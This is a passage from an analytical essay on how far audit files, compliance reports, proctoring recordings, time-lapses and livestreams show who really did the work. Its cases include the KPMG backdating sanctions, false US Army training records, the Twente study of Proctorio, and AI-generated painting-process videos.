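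Maltby's most damaging criticism is about how Power selected his evidence. Power had called for researchers to concentrate on finding the negative consequences of auditing, and anyone who looks only for harm is likely to find some. Maltby cited Hood and colleagues, who studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined. They suggested that Power had picked cases because they showed the effect he was trying to explain.

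Maltby also thought that Power had left out the people who benefit from a good audit, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them. Audits can produce findings the client doesn't want. In 1997, an Ernst & Young audit found lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made shoes for Nike. Maltby suspected that academics and doctors liked Power's theory because they resented having to account for themselves. That may explain the theory's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

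These objections are strong against a claim about society as a whole, but weaker against the narrower claim that people who expect an inspection will write for the inspector, which could be true even if audits were becoming rarer. Power has since emphasized the narrower claim more. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he acknowledged the complaint that he had never identified a mechanism, and answered it with the model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021). According to the model, keeping an audit trail gets people into the habit of producing accounts that others can audit, which leads them to produce more such accounts. He added that auditing is not inherently harmful and "may be value-enhancing".

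### The KPMG case

The accounting firm KPMG provides a well-documented example of people writing for an inspector. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, selects finished audits and inspects them in Audit Quality Reviews. The inspectors start from the audit file. The audits the FRC selected included KPMG's audits of Regenersis for the year to June 2014 and of the construction company Carillion for 2016.

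An independent tribunal heard the case over five weeks in early 2022. *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), the FRC's announcement of the result, reports that KPMG staff created documents during both inspections and told the inspectors that they dated from the audits. *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) adds that the staff also altered existing documents. Their excuse was that someone had left the papers off the file by mistake, which was plausible because real files do have gaps.

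The Regenersis document was a working paper on goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. It included false statements that the team had done certain audit work. The tribunal found that two of the staff, Alistair Wright and Adam Bennett, had acted dishonestly.

Several months after KPMG had finished auditing Carillion, staff preparing for an inspection of the audit produced minutes of year-end "clearance" meetings and an Excel spreadsheet on how the team had selected contracts to test. The meetings were with the auditors of Carillion's overseas businesses, according to *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG* by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the barristers' chambers that supplied two of the regulator's counsel.

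Pratik Paw, who was 25 and had not yet qualified as an accountant, had volunteered to help with the inspection. According to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*, Wright told Paw to copy the minutes into an old document. Paw said he did so without thinking. The tribunal did not accept this because it could see no conceivable reason to backdate the minutes except to pass them off as notes made at the time.

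The tribunal found that the minutes were misleading about when and why the staff had written them. A further allegation, about what the minutes said, was not proved, so the minutes might describe the meetings accurately. The false date still mattered because it hid the fact that the staff wrote them to get through an inspection. People who take minutes at a meeting don't know what an inspector will ask about it later. Minutes that openly carried the later date would have been an ordinary reconstruction, and the inspectors could have allowed for that.

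The goodwill paper and the spreadsheet had more wrong with them than a false date. The tribunal found that Richard Kitchen had used the spreadsheet to claim that the team had done audit work it had not done.

KPMG admitted that it was liable for what its staff had done. The tribunal fined the firm £20 million, which it reduced to £14.4 million because KPMG had reported itself, co-operated and made admissions. KPMG also received a severe reprimand, agreed to pay £3.95 million towards the regulator's costs and had to appoint an independent reviewer of how it deals with inspections. The individual sanctions include exclusion from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales:

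| Person | Role at KPMG | Fine | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan | Partner in charge of the Carillion audit | £250,000 | 10 years |
| Alistair Wright | Senior manager | £45,000 | 8 years |
| Adam Bennett | Manager, later senior manager | £40,000 | 8 years |
| Richard Kitchen | Senior manager | £30,000 | 7 years |
| Stuart Smith | Led the Regenersis audit | £150,000 | 3 years |
| Pratik Paw | Assistant manager | None (severe reprimand) | None |

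The tribunal found that Meehan, Wright, Bennett and Kitchen had been dishonest about the minutes, and that Paw had acted without integrity but not dishonestly. Smith settled before the hearing. In the FRC's *Settlement with KPMG LLP and Stuart Smith* (2022), he admitted that he was responsible for misleading statements to the inspectors and had been reckless about whether they were misleading.

The inspectors did not catch any of this themselves. The tribunal said the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it. The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018, after KPMG reported concerns about the Carillion inspection, and added Regenersis in July 2019, after a second report from the firm (FRC, 2021). Nobody can tell from this case how many other inspectors have accepted similar papers, because one that goes undetected looks like any other page in the file.

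The tribunal relied on emails and other documents from the time, which KPMG handed over, to establish what had happened. Staff had sent those emails to get the job done, not to satisfy an inspector. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to a file, might have exposed the false dates sooner, but it could not have shown whether anyone had done the goodwill work.

### Had KPMG audited Carillion properly?

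The complaint about the inspections did not allege that KPMG had done either audit badly or that either company's accounts were wrong, so the £14.4 million fine is not evidence either way. The FRC investigated the Carillion audits separately and published its findings in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023).

KPMG gave Carillion's 2016 accounts a clean opinion on 1 March 2017. In July and September that year, Carillion announced £1.045 billion of provisions, mostly for expected losses on contracts, and it went into liquidation in January 2018. The Financial Reporting Council found an unusually large number of breaches in the audits for 2014 to 2016. KPMG had often accepted management's estimates without properly challenging them, even when they looked unreasonable.

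The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* reports that KPMG tested some of Carillion's contracts closely but did very little work on the rest, which brought in over £1.4 billion of revenue in 2016. KPMG identified more than £600 million at risk on the contracts that worried it most, then accepted provisions of £50.1 million as reasonable.

The audit file was already unreliable when the minutes and the spreadsheet were belatedly added to it. The team finished some of its procedures more than six weeks after KPMG signed the audit report, but recorded them as if it had finished them beforehand. Meehan sometimes told staff to record that he had reviewed papers without making sure that he had.

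For the 2014–2016 audits, the FRC fined KPMG £26.5 million, reduced to £18.55 million, and Meehan £500,000, reduced to £350,000. It also fined a related firm, KPMG Audit plc, £2.45 million, after a discount, for its audit of certain transactions in Carillion's 2013 accounts. The FRC found that Meehan had lacked integrity in recording his reviews, but it did not find the poor auditing dishonest, and it found most of the breaches unintentional. A truthful file would not have made this a good audit, because an auditor can honestly record a manager's explanation without having tried hard to find out whether it was true.

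### More training than the year could hold

Unlike KPMG's staff, US Army officers may not always have been able to do all the required work and record it honestly. A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that the army required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available, enough for at most 86% of the requirement.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, retired officers who taught and did research at the U.S. Army War College, wanted to know what happened when commanders had to report on their training. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), they held discussions with scores of officers, from captains at two training bases to former brigade commanders, and with Pentagon staff who received such reports. Officers tended to begin by firmly denying that they reported falsely. After about 20 minutes, they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then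 they gave examples more freely.

One captain described a nine-man squad that picked its smartest member to take an online course nine times and print a certificate for each man. Another officer recalled a unit that met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault prevention training by calling the platoons over the radio and saying "Don't touch girls". A third said companies had to report on the week by Wednesday, so they described events that had not happened yet.

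The practice extended to the counselling sessions that officers are supposed to hold with subordinates every quarter. According to Wong and Gerras, these rarely took place, but people filled in dates for them anyway, taking care to avoid weekends. A weekday date is therefore little evidence that a session took place, since anyone inventing a date would pick a weekday.

Most of the people who received the reports didn't believe them. One officer at the Pentagon said, "We don't trust our compliance data", and others admitted they had sent similar reports. If every unit reports 100% whether or not it did the training, the reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and headquarters learns nothing from them. But headquarters could still answer Congress on time, so both sides had a reason to continue.

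Wong and Gerras concluded that most officers routinely lie, which is more than their method can establish. They did not interview a random sample, count how many officers admitted to false reports or compare any reports with the training behind them. They also pressed people who at first denied it, and some may have offered a good story in the end. The interviews are better evidence of how officers produce false reports than of how many they produce. The count of days is firmer, but it was 13 years old by then, and it shows only that the requirement was impossible to meet. A 2012 army inspection supports it, having found that companies at each of the 16 locations visited were unable to complete all their required training and administration while preparing to deploy. In the monograph's closing part, which a website republished as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, Wong and Gerras conceded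 that the problem might be as old as the army.

They recommended cutting the number of requirements and asked leaders to accept a unit reporting only 85% compliance in some areas. Commanders who can safely admit to 85% have less reason to claim 100%, so their reports become useful again.

### When inspection improves the work

The officers in these stories had no reason to expect anyone to check their reports against the training. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone does check. The state required highly polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. British companies also pay their auditors, and the FRC thought Carillion's importance as a client had put KPMG's objectivity at risk.

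In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system. These factories no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year auditors could earn more by being accurate. The researchers also took their own readings in both groups, so they could judge the results without relying on the auditors' reports.

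Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent readings showed that 59% did. If the auditors never accused an innocent factory, roughly 88% of the factories that broke the limit still got a clean report (52 out of 59). Every factory that met the limit also got one, so these factories were only about 1.1 times as likely to get a clean report as those that broke it (the likelihood ratio).

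Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. If that held for particulates, the ratio for a clean report would have risen to nearly 6. The new system also led factories to cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The researchers changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked at the same time, so the main comparison can't show how much each change mattered. The engineers also had an advantage over the FRC's inspectors, because they could remeasure a chimney that was still smoking.

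In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the chance of a government audit was normally about 4%. The government told a randomly chosen group of villages that it would certainly audit them. Olken had engineers dig into the finished roads, measure the rock and gravel, and estimate what the materials and labour should have cost. He then compared these estimates with what each village said it had spent. The engineers' measurements did not depend on receipts, which a village could tidy up before the auditors came. The promise of an audit reduced the missing money by eight percentage points.

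## What does exam proctoring establish about who did the work?

Olken's engineers could dig into a road to find out what a village had built, but examiners have no comparable physical evidence, so they have long relied on watching students work. Remote proctoring monitors students through their own computers, and many universities adopted it when the COVID-19 pandemic closed their exam halls in 2020.

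### What each step can observe

A remotely proctored exam usually begins with the student holding an identity card up to the webcam. A clear picture is good evidence of who sat down to take the exam. The student then turns the camera around the room, which shows whatever was in view during those few seconds.

The software records the student through the webcam and microphone throughout the exam. Some products also record the screen or lock down the browser so that the student can't search the internet, print or copy text. A reviewer can see the student's face and hear the room, but usually can't see anything below the student's chest.

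Software then searches the recording for behaviour that might indicate cheating. Proctorio, a widely used product, tracks head and eye movements, noise, typing and whether the student leaves the room. It counts "abnormalities", or ways a student differs from the rest of the group, and calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more is high. Teachers set the weight of each behaviour and can change it after the exam, so the same recording can get very different scores.

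Human review comes last. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) describes review by a lecturer, a teaching assistant or an employee of the proctoring company, either during the exam or afterwards. With one product, two of the company's proctors reviewed every recording, and the lecturer could then check the moments they had marked.

None of these steps records where an answer came from. The footage, like the pupil's handwriting, is mainly evidence of who was at the desk.

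### The Twente experiment

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested whether Proctorio could catch students who were cheating. They paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam on a first-year course they had already completed. They told six to cheat by any technical means they could devise and five to act nervously, in case this set off false alarms. The other 19 took the exam as they normally would. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per student, without knowing what each student had been told to do.

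Proctorio flagged nobody on its default settings. The reviewers caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The two highest suspicion levels, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students.

A university could ignore the threshold of 60 and have staff review the highest-scoring fifth of students, as Eindhoven University of Technology recommends. Only one of the six cheaters was in that group, about as many as a random fifth would include. When the researchers gave more weight to sound, some cheaters scored over 60, but so did some honest students. The researchers then looked for settings that would expose each cheater individually, which a real examiner couldn't do without already knowing who cheated. Three of the six did not reach the top fifth under any settings.

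The human reviewers also depended on the software. They watched a whole recording only if its suspicion level was above 30, and three of the cheaters scored 25 or less. Reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they struggled to concentrate, and they all ended up clicking through the highlights. Many room scans were blurred or missed the desk, and some identity pictures were too unclear for reviewers to recognise the student.

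Bergmans and colleagues concluded that Proctorio's sensitivity, the share of cheaters it catches, is "very close to zero". It missed all six cheaters in their experiment, but six are too few to establish a rate near zero. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 0 to about 46%, because software that caught 46% of such cheaters would still miss six in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). The experiment does refute claims of high sensitivity, since software that caught 90% of these cheaters would miss all six only once in a million tries. The interval for the human reviewers is even wider, from less than 1% to about 64%.

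These calculations treat the six cheaters as independent, but the cheaters knew who the others were, could compare plans and mostly chose similar methods. They were also unusually skilled with computers and had nothing to lose if someone caught them, so ordinary students in a real exam might be easier to catch. But an earlier informal trial at Twente suggested that Proctorio would hardly ever notice old-fashioned methods such as cheat sheets.

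If we take the reviewers' results at face value, 96% of honest students and 83% of cheaters raised no suspicion in the review. A clean review then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 (0.96 / 0.83) in favor of honesty, roughly the same as a clean report from Gujarat's old pollution auditors. A clean result from the software alone had a ratio of 1.

### Does a camera stop people cheating?

Proctoring could prevent cheating even if it rarely detects any, and most of the students at Twente thought it would. Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a webcam would easily show two friends sitting together and conferring, and none of the six cheaters tried that. But for less obvious methods, the deterrent depends on students overestimating their chance of being caught, and they may stop doing so once they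 have discussed their experiences with each other.

Researchers have measured deterrence by comparing scores on proctored and unproctored exams. Alessio and colleagues studied an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio, where 180 students enrolled in nine sections. The instructors of four sections had some or all of their tests proctored on video. Among the 147 students in the analysis, scores averaged 74% on proctored tests and 89% on unproctored ones. After adjusting for differences between the tests, sections and students, the researchers estimated the gap at 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 20). Students used 20% of the allowed time on proctored tests and 41% on unproctored ones. The researchers suspected that students had spent the extra time looking up answers.

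Proctoring was not assigned at random, and instructors who chose it may have differed in other ways. But the gap in scores also appeared when the same students took some tests on camera and others off it. More students dropped out of the proctored sections (15 of 80, against 7 of 100). If these were mainly weaker students, the true gap was larger than the measured one. One section used a locked browser without a camera for some tests, and its students scored at least as well as unwatched students elsewhere. This suggests the camera made the difference, although a single section could have been unusual.

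Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, compared exam scores in two online courses before and after the courses introduced webcam recording. The content and assessments stayed the same, but average scores fell in both courses, by 10 to 20% according to the summary by Bergmans and colleagues. Students' characteristics also predicted their scores better once the cameras were on, as we would expect if some students had previously scored higher than their own knowledge warranted.

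Other studies have found much smaller differences. Hylton, Levy and Dringus (2016), in *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, compared two groups with the same course, instructor and exams. The unproctored group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. That group also took significantly longer, so if these students used the extra time to look things up, it helped them little. In a study of 974 economics students by Vazquez and colleagues, which Bergmans and colleagues also summarise, unproctored online students scored 5% higher than remotely proctored ones on the first exam and only 0.8% higher on the second.

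### Less cheating or more anxiety?

Scores may fall under proctoring because fewer students cheat, because honest students do worse when a camera is on them, or both. If 12 points of a 17-point gap came from cheating and 5 from anxiety, the averages would be the same as if cheating explained the whole gap. Hylton and colleagues thought anxiety might explain the small difference they found.

*Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 students at a public university in the American Midwest about exams they had taken through Proctorio. Most found proctored exams more stressful. Students who were more anxious about proctoring got lower exam scores, but this link almost disappeared after the researchers accounted for general test anxiety. Worry about a false accusation was unrelated to scores. Woldeab and Brothen concluded that neither anxiety nor worry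 directly affected performance.

Their data can't establish that, because every student in the survey had taken proctored exams, leaving no unproctored group for comparison. The statistical model also predicted final exam scores partly from mid-term scores, which were also from proctored exams. If anxiety lowered a student's score by a few marks on every exam, the mid-term scores would already reflect it, and the anxiety questions would seem to add nothing to the prediction. In an earlier study by the same researchers, anxiety was more strongly associated with low scores among 44 students who took their final exam remotely than among 587 who took it in a test centre, mainly because of the most anxious students.

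Anxiety would have to be severe to lower an average student's score by 17 points, so reduced cheating probably explains much of the larger gaps. Reduced cheating also fits the shorter times at Miami and the more predictable scores in Dendir and Maxwell's courses better than anxiety does. But none of these studies can show how many of the lost points honest students would have earned without the camera.

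Students may dislike proctoring and still want it. *Exploring the Impact* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2024) reports surveys of 321 students on a fully online course, who answered after each of four Proctorio exams on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they leaned towards agreeing that the system was fair (3.70), that it made them anxious (3.57), and that proctoring reduces cheating and makes their results more legitimate to employers and graduate schools (3.48). The paper reports that a majority would choose online proctoring over a classroom exam, but the average answer was 3.08, almost exactly neutral. A university has good reason to care whether students trust its exams, but their trust is not evidence that the exams catch or deter cheats.

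### Having to look honest

Honest students on camera have to take the exam while also avoiding looking like they're cheating. One student in the 2021 survey felt that "looking off to the distance is a bad thing" because someone might take it for cheating. Another was still a little worried about an email window that had popped up, despite closing it immediately. At Twente, Proctorio flagged students for looking away when they were restless or working on paper, and for noise outside. It also compares students with their classmates, so honest students have to behave like everybody else. Like Sartre's pupil, they may use up attention they need for the exam by trying to look attentive.

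Honest students and cheaters both have to perform for the camera by typing quietly and looking at the screen. Five of the six cheaters at Twente did this well enough to go undetected. A recording of this behavior is therefore close to a staged record, even when the student is honest.

Some students suffer badly from false flags, or from trying to avoid them. Woldeab and Brothen cite interviews in *The Washington Post* with students who feared losing scholarships or jobs if they were accused, and who might have to prove that the software was wrong. Some had wept, or urinated at their desks because they weren't allowed to leave the screen. Even a suspicion that proves unfounded can delay a result. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the main entrance test for American law schools, warns in *Upcoming Changes to the LSAT Process* that score holds can significantly delay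 the reporting of scores to law schools.

An innocent student accused of cheating on an exam usually has little evidence to offer in their defense. Someone accused over an essay might produce its version history, but a multiple-choice exam leaves almost no record of how the student reached the answers.

### How many flagged students are innocent?

Suppose that 1,000 students take a proctored exam and 50 of them cheat. The proctoring system, including human review, flags 40% of cheaters and 4% of honest students. The 40% figure is generous, since it is near the top of the range for the software that is consistent with the Twente experiment. The 4% figure is roughly the rate at which the Twente reviewers suspected honest students.

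The system flags 20 cheaters (40% of 50) and 38 honest students (4% of 950), so 66% of the 58 flagged students are innocent. The flag is still useful evidence, because cheaters are 10 times as likely as honest students to be flagged (a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.04). But a university that treated a flag as proof would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy. It could reasonably use a flag as a reason to look further, for instance by asking the student to explain some answers aloud.

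If 200 of the students had cheated, the same system would flag 80 cheaters and 32 honest students, and 71% of the flags would be correct. So the university needs to know how common cheating is before it can interpret a flag, but it introduced proctoring partly because it didn't know.

Of the 942 students who aren't flagged, 30 (about 3%) cheated. A clean recording therefore lowers the probability that a student cheated from 5% to about 3%.

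False flags also add up over a degree. With a 4% risk at each exam, an honest student who takes 20 exams has a 56% chance of getting at least one, if the flags are independent. They probably aren't, because a student who always looks at the ceiling to think could get flagged repeatedly, while a classmate who stares at the screen never does.

### The return to exam centres

Several examining bodies have now given up on remote exams. PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025) reports that the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, told them in autumn 2025 that most remote exams would end in March 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) lists exceptions for cases such as medical need or the lack of an exam centre. ACCA's chief executive, Helen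 Brand, blamed cheating methods that were developing faster than the safeguards, saying that "people who want to do bad things are probably working at a quicker pace" (quoted in The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*).

The LSAT also ended most remote testing in August 2026. LSAC had introduced it during the pandemic and had let candidates choose between home and a test centre since 2023. In August 2025 it suspended the online test in mainland China after reports of widespread, systematic cheating there, according to National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*. That month, 39% of the 26,559 people who took the test did so remotely, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. Now only some people who live far from a centre or have certain medical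 or disability-related needs can test remotely. LSAC gave security as its main reason, but it also expects fewer technical problems and score holds, which should benefit honest candidates too.

Both bodies have seen more of their own cases than outsiders have, but the reasons they give publicly are judgements, not measured rates of cheating. An earlier study suggests otherwise. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* examined grades from a Dutch economics programme and found no convincing evidence that students cheated more in remotely proctored exams than in face-to-face ones. Since the pandemic, however, students have gained AI tools that can answer many exam questions in seconds.

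In England, the worry is mostly about unsupervised work. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report by the universities regulator, found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, that software for detecting AI-written work is unreliable, and that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. The regulator has urged universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). The University of Bath already divides its assessments into two kinds, according to Fleming and Harrison-Graves's *Making AI work for students* (2026). Students either work in a closed environment without AI or take an assessment designed on the assumption that they will use it. In the second kind, examiners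 don't need to find out whether a student used AI, but they still have to find out what the student can do.

Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, disagrees with the regulator. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), she argues that exams in exam halls would be a poor test of students' skills. Her objection is about what an exam measures, so it would apply even if nobody cheated.

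An exam centre is more secure than a bedroom mainly because the examiners choose the room, desk and computer, so they have less need to work out from a recording what a student might have hidden. But students still bring their own clothes and glasses. Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that England's exam boards must train invigilators to deal with wearable technology before next summer's GCSE and A-level exams. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an expert says a New Zealand case involving AI glasses is only "the tip of the iceberg" and doubts that banning the devices will solve the problem.

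## Can a livestream, a time-lapse or a version history prove who made something?

Nobody can watch an illustrator work on a picture at home for a month the way an exam board can watch students in a hall for three hours. A client who wants to know how she made it therefore depends on the records she chooses to keep.

Many artists were already making such records for other reasons. People enjoy watching time-lapses, which condense hours of drawing into a minute or less. YouTube (2024) counted over 150 million views of videos related to "speed painting" in the first five months of that year. Other artists use the videos to learn techniques, such as how to layer colours for an underwater scene. These viewers lose little if the artist has cut out mistakes and breaks.

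Image generators, which produce a picture from a written description, gave people a reason to doubt who had made a picture. People often can't tell by looking. In May 2026, an anonymous artist posted part of a real Monet as if it were AI-generated, and Fortune (2026) reports that commenters confidently criticized it, one in more than 700 words. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, cite an experiment in which 12,500 people tried to identify AI-generated images. They were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

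So people began asking to see the process. By July 2024, Boing Boing was calling requests for time-lapses "a key proofing method". In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists' attitudes to generative AI, one interviewee had heard from fan artists that they now record time-lapses so that nobody accuses them of using AI.

### The Moran and Square Enix disputes

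In December 2022, the Vietnam-based illustrator Ben Moran posted a picture, *A Muse in Warzone*, on r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. The moderators removed it and banned Moran for breaking their rule against AI art. According to Vice's *I Don't Believe You*, a colleague at Moran's studio had started the picture as a commission, and Moran had spent about 100 hours finishing it. Moran offered the moderators "the process or the PSD file", a Photoshop file that can keep the sketch, the figures and the background on separate layers.

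The moderators had not asked for evidence. One replied that even if Moran had painted the picture, it was "so obviously" an AI-prompted design "that it doesn't matter", and advised Moran to find a different style. Artnet News reports that the moderator then muted Moran for 30 days.

Moran posted the reference pictures behind the work on Twitter, but Parka Blogs agreed with a commenter that a reference board proves only that someone put it together. Someone who had used a generator could make the same board afterwards. The layered file would have been better evidence, because an impostor would have had to make the sketch and the layers separately. But no file could have changed the mind of a moderator who thought it didn't matter how Moran had made the picture. Another moderator told Vice that reversing the decision would let "online trolls" dictate to the forum.

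The game publisher Square Enix faced a similar accusation in June 2026 over the box art for a *Kingdom Hearts* collection. Fans noticed that Donald Duck had five fingers on one hand, one too many for a Disney character. Kotaku reports that they also found other oddities, including the gears on a clock tower. An earlier version had grouped the characters near the centre. The new one spread them out, which meant filling in details that had been hidden, such as Donald's hand, as Gach (2026) explains in *The Kingdom Hearts AI Art Controversy Has Be Cleared Up*. Some fans suspected that an AI tool had filled in those details.

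On 22 June, Koselke (2026) reported in *Kingdom Hearts Collection cover art quietly changes following accusations of AI generation* that Square Enix had changed the art without comment. At the end of July, a spokesperson said that the development team had made the art without generative AI and that the problems came from "human error". The company gave little detail about what had happened, and the writer at Nintendo Wire was still not convinced.

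The denial is some evidence, because a company takes a risk if it lies about this. But a company with something to hide would probably have issued the same statement and corrected the hand too. A dated working file in which somebody had drawn the extra finger would have been much stronger evidence.

### Software that generates the process

In July 2024, developers released *Paints-Undo*, a family of AI models that takes a finished picture and generates a sequence of steps by which someone might have drawn it. One model treats every picture as the result of 1,000 operations, such as brush strokes. Given the picture and a number of operations to undo, it generates an image of how the canvas might have looked at that point. The software does this five to seven times, and a second model generates the frames in between.

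The software typically produces a 25-second video in five to ten minutes on a powerful home graphics card. The video can show sketching, inking, colouring and flipping the canvas from left to right. It can even show a change of mind about the whole picture, which a viewer might take as a sign that a person was thinking.

The developers intended the models for studying how people draw and for showing artists other ways to build up a picture. They told users not to generate false information. Boing Boing doubted that the tool would help cheats much, because every extra frame gives viewers another chance to spot a mistake.

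Developers have since worked on some of those mistakes. According to *Loomis Painter* (2025), Paints-Undo tends to rush the early stages and is somewhat inconsistent from frame to frame, while another tool, ProcessPainter, generates only eight frames. The Loomis Painter tool starts with broad background colours and works towards the details, as many painters do. It can also generate a pencil-drawing process from a painting. *Birth of a Painting* (2025) found that in videos from two other tools, the picture still tended to change in patches, without the individual strokes of a human painter.

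By October 2026, users could also control the order of work. Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes*, describe a system that first predicts which parts of the canvas change at each moment, then generates the colours. A user can have it "unpaint" a mountain, for example, while the rest of the landscape stays finished. They trained it on 132 videos of acrylic painting in about eight hours on a single processor.

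Its best scores come from tests in which the researchers took the map of changes from a real video of the same painting, and someone faking a video wouldn't have a real one. The scores also measure how closely the generated frames match real ones, not whether they would fool a suspicious client.

Still, these tools make time-lapses weaker evidence even for artists who have never used them. In the invented gallery, real artists' videos likewise lost most of their value as evidence once impostors could easily generate their own. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because it depends on how many impostors use the tools.

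Paints-Undo's typical output is smaller than 550 pixels on its longest side. Three hours of full-size footage would therefore be much harder to fake than a short clip, but people like time-lapses because they are short.

Members of a Chinese art community told Shen and colleagues that suspected artists used to release recordings and layered files, but that these lost credibility as they became easier to fake. The comic artist David Revoy shares time-lapses of his work and is still accused of using AI. He collected dozens of these comments in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026). Many of the commenters may never have watched one of his videos, so the comments don't show that the videos fail to persuade people.

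### Real footage of staged work

People can fake a process video without an AI video tool. O'Toole (2025), in *Art TikTok's trend of eraser artists*, documented "eraser artist" as a new term for someone who makes deceptive process videos. Judging by the name, these people rub out a finished picture and play the footage backwards so that it looks like drawing. Each frame of such a video would be a real recording of a canvas.

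A genuine video of someone painting is good evidence that a person painted the picture, but not that a person designed it. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes a practice it calls "human washing". If one of these artists filmed the job, the footage could run for hours without a cut and pass any test for tampering, but the design would still have come from an AI.

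### What being live adds

A livestreamer cannot cut a mistake or run the footage backwards before anyone sees it. On a forum run by Escape Motions, which makes painting software, users worried by Paints-Undo discussed adding digital stamps to time-lapses. One recommended streaming instead, with a camera pointed at the artist's hands.

Most artists who stream are not trying to prove anything. Fraser and colleagues, as summarised by Shen and colleagues, interviewed creative streamers, analysed their broadcasts and found that seeing unedited work helps viewers trust an artist's skill. But slow work can bore an audience and leave the artist feeling vulnerable, so many artists are reluctant to stream all of it. Creators also change how they work to keep viewers interested. A stream may therefore accurately record one session but be a poor guide to how the artist works alone, much as an overseer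 at the phone factory Bernstein studied saw a method that the operators dropped when he left.

Shen and colleagues studied a Chinese community whose members commission anime-style drawings of characters. Members settle accusations of AI use with an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet in which the stream is meant as proof. The accuser and the artist agree on terms, and each usually gives an intermediary a stake of two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture live, and experienced artists and commissioners vote on whether she used AI for the disputed one.

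In several cases, the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only after the stream had started. One interviewee said this left "no time at all to use AI". But image generators can produce a picture in seconds, so a surprise subject is not enough unless the artist is also filmed continuously, so that viewers would notice them consulting a generated image. Some streams show both the screen and the artist's hands.

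Livestream viewers can also interrupt with questions the artist didn't anticipate, which they can't do with a recording. During one stream, viewers asked to see the artist's other hand and a replay of the canvas. They also asked whether an AI image had just appeared in her photo album.

### Can draw it, or did draw it?

Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these bets, including 11 accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists (two people played two roles). Participants thought the test worked best when the artist plainly lacked the skill to draw the disputed picture. One said ten minutes of sketching could be enough.

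The test is much weaker against a good artist who used AI to save time, because she can draw a convincing picture when challenged. One interviewee recalled a well-known case in which many people believed that an artist had retouched a picture with AI, even though he clearly had the ability to do the work himself. Like the pupil's long multiplication, the stream is evidence of what somebody can do, but it may not show how they made an earlier picture.

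A camera also doesn't always show who is being tested. One accuser found that the person negotiating with her was a spokesperson for another artist. Interviewees also admitted that someone could keep a reference picture off camera.

An honest artist can also do badly on a livestream. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work. Early mockery from viewers ruined her concentration, and she was not satisfied with the result. Another stream limited toilet breaks to five minutes. Some artists avoided correcting lines in case it looked suspicious, although corrections are a normal part of drawing. Artists who work in bursts, or put a picture aside for a week to think about it, can't show their usual process in one evening.

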